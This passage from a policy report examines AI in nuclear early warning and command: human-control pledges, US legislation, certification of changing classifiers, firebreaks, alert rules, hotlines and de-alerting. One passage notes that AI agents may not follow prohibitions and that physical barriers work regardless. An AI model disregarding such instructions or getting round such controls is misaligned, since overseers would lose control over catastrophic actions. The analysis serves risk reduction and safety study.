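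An off switch further weakens the threat of automatic retaliation. A president who can switch an American dead hand from manual to automatic can presumably switch it back, so an opponent could wait for the president to lose nerve. Proving that no off switch existed might require revealing how the system worked, which would help an enemy disable it.

Even a fully believed threat may give an opponent little reason to comply. In the first survey, automation raised the expected chance of nuclear use by 12 points if NATO defied Putin, but it also raised the expected chance of accidental use by 13 points if NATO did not. Defying him therefore added about as much danger as it would have without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could still make people back down, and it might, but backing down would not remove the risk of an accident while the automated system stayed on.

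A government that wanted the strongest possible threat of automatic retaliation would have to remove the off switch and any human veto. It then could not stop a launch based on a false warning, even if its officers recognized the error as quickly as NORAD's did in June 1980.

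## Safeguards on AI and on changes of alert

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. Their promises mainly concern machines launching missiles without a person's decision. But a false warning can do harm earlier, when an officer assesses a missile report or a commander raises the alert level, and most of the promises do not cover those steps. Engineering rules and alert procedures could fill much of this gap. USSTRATCOM may already have some of them, but its current procedures are secret.

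### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects most of the official statements. It finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, so the last three columns of the table rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

| Commitment | Key words | Decision to use weapons | Warning assessment | Change of alert |
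|---|---|---|---|---|
| British defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| US, British and French working paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
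| Section 1638 of the US defense act for 2025 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying it out is covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
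| Russian treaty report, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| US treaty report, May 2026 | "for informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment" | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |

"Informing" is the most useful word in the table because the promise to keep a human in the loop should then apply to the warning system, where NORAD's assessment of a missile report informs the president's decision. The promise does not specify how much the human has to check. It also does not cover most alert decisions, because officials can raise the alert level without anyone deciding whether to use a weapon. Shanahan points out that the 2022 working paper never mentions AI.

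The Russian and Indian phrases are so vague that a broad reading could include alert levels. Russia prefers vague wording, at least in international agreements. In a 2024 comment to the United Nations, it accepted human control as an important constraint on military AI but opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not define them. That is true, but states usually settle such definitions by negotiating an agreement.

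The United States itself once proposed broader language. The first draft of its Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines launched in 2023, contained the "informing and executing" wording, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

These promises do make it harder for a government to build an automatic launch system openly. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that keeping machines from taking over nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support that argument, because people controlled the weapons throughout.

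### American law

Section 1638 is the main US law on AI in nuclear command. In the text listed in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress first expresses the opinion that AI could strengthen "early warning networks" and strategic communications, and calls for particular care that AI does not expose critical weapons to compromise. The law then makes it US policy that AI should not weaken three safeguards: the way weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision.

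A launch based on a false warning could satisfy all three. The weapons would work as designed, the order would be authentic, and people would turn the keys. The section also contains no test, reporting duty or penalty. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning.

Congress may soon add a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act for 2027 that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's wider rules on military AI would also require ways for people to intervene, a fail-safe return to manual control, and tests "in realistic operational environments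 against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses.

If the Pentagon applied that record to warning software, it could matter more for nuclear warning than the launch ban. NORAD kept no such record of its computers' failures before June 1980. But the office that would oversee the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The committee also left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

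The draft is not yet law. The House narrowly passed its own version in July 2026, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest over the war with Iran, as War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports. As of mid-November, the two chambers still had to negotiate a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

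### The 2026 treaty conference

For a few days in May 2026, diplomats reviewing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) had a draft that covered both AI and alert levels. The treaty's members promise to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and pursue disarmament. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) compares the versions of the draft. The second revision called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. It also urged the nuclear powers to keep the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and to set up agreements on notification and data exchange.

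The conference president cut all of this from the third revision, issued on May 21. The nuclear powers now only had to "explore voluntary measures", and the passage on AI became a general reference to discussing emerging technologies. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command.

The conference did not adopt even the weaker text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that this was the third review conference in a row without an agreed result. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The US delegation insisted on keeping it and Iran refused to accept it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. AI did not cause the failure, and adopting the text would not have created a rule on human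 control.

The UN General Assembly had already adopted clearer wording in a nonbinding resolution in December 2025. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the resolution, which urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that command systems that include AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The first phrase is broad enough to cover warning software, but it does not mention changes of alert or specify how much oversight is enough.

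### Certifying software that keeps changing

In nuclear certification, engineers establish that equipment meets the standards for nuclear missions before anyone relies on it. The detailed rules for NC3 are secret, but the general method is known from other safety-critical work. Engineers write down what the equipment must do, trace each requirement to a part of the design, test the result and then control every later change. This keeps faulty designs and careless modifications out of service. It works best on hardware and on software that doesn't change.

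A machine-learning classifier is hard to trace in this way because no line of its code contains the rule for recognizing a launch. Certifiers have to rely much more on tests, and after each update, earlier test results are weaker evidence of how the classifier will behave.

Suppose the goal is 95 percent confidence that a warning tool raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the rate used in the earlier examples. By the 3/n rule, the tool must run for about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, without a false alarm. If developers update the tool every three months, each version runs for only about 2,200 hours. Having no false alarms in that time would show only that the version probably raises fewer than 12 a year.

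Certifiers could instead replay years of recorded sensor data through each new version in a few days. This would be a good test of how the tool performs in ordinary conditions, as long as the developers had not trained it on the same recordings. It would be much less useful for testing performance in a crisis, because there are no recordings of a nuclear attack on the United States.

A simple remedy is to freeze the software. USSTRATCOM could certify one version, prevent it from learning while in use and forbid updates during a crisis except to repair a dangerous fault. A frozen tool would not recognize a new type of missile or decoy, and known security holes would stay open longer. For nuclear warning these drawbacks seem acceptable, because officers would at least be using the version that engineers had tested.

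*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists paper by a policy fellow, proposes that the government agree on a common method for assessing the risks of AI before integrating it into nuclear systems. Five Pentagon and nuclear-weapons bodies, including USSTRATCOM, would write the method together. It would measure how often a tool invents information, how far operators defer to it, and how it behaves under attack. Oversight would be stricter where a failure could affect escalation, so software that models aging warheads would face lighter checks than software that assesses a launch.

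The memo would also bring the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency, DARPA, into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the arsenal between the Defense and Energy Departments. This would give AI specialists a say before officials commit money to a design. However, a framework does not set the acceptable error rate, which is the hardest decision. There is no public standard for false warnings equivalent to the one-in-a-billion standard for accidental detonation.

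### Containing an AI error

Keeping one sensor path free of AI would protect the two-sensor rule from an error common to both paths. If a machine-learning tool processed the satellite data and older rule-based software processed the radar data, a mistake in the tool could not produce false reports from both. The two paths would need separate computers as well as separate sensors, because the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 arose in computer systems downstream of the sensors.

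An AI-free radar path would come too late for the first judgment, because NORAD has to report its confidence several minutes before the northern radars can detect the missiles. Until then, NORAD could check the new tool by running the old satellite software beside it on the same heat data. Disagreements between the two would expose many software errors, but not a fault in the satellite itself. Officers would also need a rule, set in peacetime, for what to report when the two disagree, because otherwise they might believe the newer one by default.

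Displays can help keep officers from mistaking a weak signal for a strong one by showing the raw readings and the sources of uncertainty in the tool's assessment. A note such as "one satellite, faint plume, unlike anything in testing" would give an officer more information than a score of 0.97. But the officer has to notice the note, and the tool may fail to flag an unfamiliar event.

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants "firebreaks," automatic barriers that block an action until a person approves it. For example, warning software would have no physical connection to the systems that authorize a launch. A physical barrier has an advantage over an instruction, especially with AI agents, because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions. Shanahan expects it to be far harder to enforce prohibitions on an agent than to direct it toward a task.

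A firebreak of this kind stops software from triggering a launch directly, but people can still relay a false assessment by telephone, as they did with the false reports of 1980 in a conference call. Kimball's wording covers more than most, because the barriers would also block "escalation without human approval". Read broadly, that would prevent software from ordering an alert, which none of the promises in the table clearly does.

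Testing should include the people who will use the software. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, along with simulated attacks on both the AI and its users. A complete trial would mix simulated missile attacks with false alarms, so that evaluators could count both missed attacks and mistaken warnings. If they counted only one, a tool that always gave the same answer could score well. The tests also have to run on equipment separate from live systems, because in November 1979 a simulated attack reached live screens.

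Finally, crews need a fallback that works without AI, in case the tool fails or they suspect tampering. The old displays alone are not enough. If AI lets NORAD handle ten times as much sensor data with the same staff, those people could not process it all by hand, so the fallback has to work with less data. Crews would also have to practice with the AI switched off, often enough that working without it in a crisis would not feel like an emergency. This practice takes training time and staff, so it would be an obvious target for cuts after several years without a failure.

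### Rules for raising and lowering the alert

Changes of alert are easier to protect than launch decisions because they usually allow more time. Generating forces takes hours or days, so an officer can often spend an hour checking the evidence first.

The most direct safeguard would require a person to confirm AI-derived evidence with another source before it is used to raise the alert level. If an AI summary indicates that Chinese launchers have left their base, an analyst would look at the original images. If software predicts an attack from thousands of small signs, someone would have to find at least one reason, independent of the software, to expect an attack. SAC adopted a simpler version of this check for its duty officer after the false alarms of June 1980.

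A strict version of this rule could keep commanders from acting on a real warning, because AI may find a pattern that no analyst can confirm in time. Early signs of attack are among the most valuable things AI could provide. Commanders could therefore act on AI evidence alone when a step is quiet and easy to reverse, such as collecting more intelligence or recalling a few specialists. They would need separate confirmation for steps an adversary could see, such as dispersing bombers. Precautions in the first minutes of a missile warning would need their own rule, since there would be no time for an hour of checking.

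Recording the evidence behind each change of alert would help prevent double counting, in which people or software treat an alert as evidence for the report that caused it. Each entry would list the observations that led to the change, with their original sources. A new report could raise the estimated threat only if it contained something not already on the list. An officer coming on shift could see, for example, that an alert depended entirely on one satellite image. Software would not receive the alert level as evidence of an attack.

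Such a record depends on people knowing where AI was involved. Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options, and warns that its output can enter planning without attribution. Disclosure would identify open use, but a sentence that an analyst copied from a chatbot might carry no label. Even with a record, someone still has to judge whether an adversary is reacting to the alert itself, for example whether Russia is moving missiles because it plans an attack or because American bombers have just dispersed.

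When commanders raise an alert, they should also decide how it will end. For example, it might lapse after 48 hours unless someone renews it with new evidence. This would help with the long-standing problem of alerts outlasting their crises, and it would limit the damage if the original evidence turned out to be an AI error. However, an adversary might wait for the deadline, and commanders might renew the alert out of habit. It seems best for the deadline to trigger a review rather than an automatic stand-down.

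### Hotlines and notifications

Governments can use a hotline to correct a mistake that one of them cannot resolve from its own data. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* classes hotlines and missile-launch notifications as measures that are less formal than arms control and are meant to prevent inadvertent war.

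The best example of what a call can do comes from September 11, 2001. By Condoleezza Rice's account, she told President Putin by phone that US forces were going on alert, and he replied that Russia had canceled an exercise and lowered its own readiness. In the earlier model's terms, Russia's reaction was below zero. But relations were fairly good at the time, and the reason for the US alert was obvious.

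Calls are much less reliable between rivals who see silence as useful. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined to speak to the US defense secretary. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that Washington and Beijing create an AI hotline and discuss how to handle AI errors. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as useful evidence of an error. A caller who says "our software made a mistake" has little chance of being believed, but sending a record of what the software did might help.

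The Institute for Security and Technology, the California research group where Mishra and Reiner work, has proposed CATALINK, a durable link that would carry simple, secure messages among the leaders of several nuclear powers if other channels fail. Even if a message gets through, the other side may choose not to answer for political reasons.

Launch notifications are a safeguard that works before a crisis starts. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles, including the planned launch and impact areas. Such notice could have prevented NORAD's threat assessment conference over the Kurile launches of March 1980. The agreement is separate from New START and did not end when that treaty expired in February 2026.

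Advance notice helps only if it reaches the people monitoring the warning systems. In January 1995 Norway told Russia about a research rocket in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. The alarm reached President Yeltsin. Governments could extend notification to bomber dispersals and large exercises, which would give both analysts and AI tools an innocent explanation to check. An attacker could send a false notice as cover, so a notice should lower suspicion but not end the search for other evidence.

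At their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that their declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three countries. If they build it, it would be the meeting's most useful result for preventing alert errors.

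### Lower day-to-day alert

De-alerting means making weapons take longer to launch. Technicians could lock a switch in each Minuteman silo so that the missile cannot fire until someone drives out and releases it, or store warheads away from the missiles. A false warning could not then cause a launch within minutes, even if an AI tool appeared to confirm it and the president believed it. In Barrett and colleagues' model, even part-time de-alerting by both the United States and Russia nearly halved the median risk of inadvertent war.

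The main argument against de-alerting silo-based missiles is that it would make them more vulnerable. An attacker would know that the missiles could not launch before its own warheads landed, so it would have one less reason to hesitate. The crews sent to restore the missiles would also be exposed on the road. Submarines at sea would still deter an attack, but the United States could not easily prove that it had de-alerted them without revealing where they were.

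Opponents also fear a race to re-alert. Suppose 40 teams can each restore five silos a day, so restoring all 400 missiles takes two days. If Russia needs the same time but starts 12 hours before Washington notices, its force will be fully ready for 12 hours while part of the American force is still locked. Leaders who fear that gap have a reason to start at the first sign of trouble, and each side can mistake the other's catching up for preparation to attack. A force on constant alert avoids this problem because its readiness does not change.

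AI could shorten the 12 hours by improving surveillance, which would make a secret head start less valuable. But an AI tool that mistook routine maintenance for re-alerting could start the race by itself.

If both sides have enough submarines or mobile missiles to retaliate, neither has much reason to race to re-alert, because a 12-hour lead in silo missiles would not save it from destruction. This argument against de-alerting is therefore strongest for a country that relies heavily on its silos, as Russia increasingly seems to, and weakest for the United States. Even so, if only one side de-alerted, the other could still launch on a false alarm, and if both did, each would find it hard to verify the other's compliance.

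For most of the past decade, Congress has also used annual defense acts to bar the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of its land-based missiles. The Senate's draft of the 2027 act would prohibit reductions in the number of these missiles deployed, according to Exchange Monitor's *SASC advances fiscal 2027 NDAA summary with SLCM-N language*.

### Dropping launch under attack

A president could instead keep the missiles on alert but stop planning to launch them before enemy warheads land. This is aimed at the most dangerous response to a false warning, which is to launch. Because the missiles stay ready, it also avoids a race to put them back on alert. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants the nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

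The United States would then probably lose most of its silo missiles in a real attack. An enemy that believed the change was real could count on destroying them, but if each Minuteman carries one warhead, as under New START, it would use about 800 warheads to destroy fewer than 400. A larger concern is that an attack might also kill the president or cut the links to the submarines before anyone ordered a response. If AI-assisted sensors could one day find submarines, losing the silos would matter much more.

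Another weakness is that outsiders could not see the change. Missiles on alert can launch in minutes under any plan, so Russia and China might not believe an American pledge and might keep their own fast-launch options. Protection against AI errors on the American side does not require them to believe it, though, because a president who would not launch on warning alone would have time to find out that a warning was false.

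Dropping launch under attack looks like the better of the two changes for the United States, provided that the country also protects its submarines and its communications with them. Training and exercises would have to change too, because crews and advisers who practice fast launches will expect a fast launch. The rules on alert changes would still be necessary, because a false warning could still lead the United States to disperse its bombers and alarm an adversary.

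### Where the proposals differ

The Federation of American Scientists, the Arms Control Association, the Institute for Security and Technology, the technology scholar Herbert Lin and the Heritage Foundation disagree more about using AI for advice than about giving it launch authority. In its memo, the Federation would allow AI in warning and decision support after careful assessment. Lin takes a similar case-by-case view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He sees benefits in planning and predictive maintenance but gives priority to avoiding catastrophic risks. Mishra and Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology put more weight on unsolved technical problems, such as how to make AI resistant to manipulation.

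Kimball trusts internal assessment less. He wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits, and favors an international body of experts to discuss further limits. His proposal would address a weakness of a purely American framework, which cannot reassure Russia or China. But nuclear powers would probably report only in general terms, because an audit that described how a warning tool fails would be very useful to anyone who wanted to deceive it.

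The sharpest disagreement is over strike options. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use AI to predict how an adversary would react to an American attack. In Peters's example, a model estimates the likelihood of different responses to a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base: a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several, and the model would have no authority over targets or courses of action.

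Kimball would bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from "adaptive nuclear targeting", the rapid design of new strikes during a war. Peters would let a commander run nuclear options through the model to see which would most likely end the conflict. A person would still choose, so the human-in-the-loop promises would allow this use, but when time is short that person can end up simply following the model's ranking.

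Peters writes that if AI can predict an adversary's behavior better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But nobody has shown that AI can do this for nuclear war. No country has ever responded to an American strike by using nuclear weapons, so there is no record to check the 2 percent estimate against. Human advisers have the same problem, but they are less likely to express a guess as a precise number. The Pentagon could start by comparing models with human experts on conventional crises, where the outcomes become known. Good results would justify using the models for conventional planning, but they would be much weaker evidence that the models can predict how a leader would respond to a nuclear strike.
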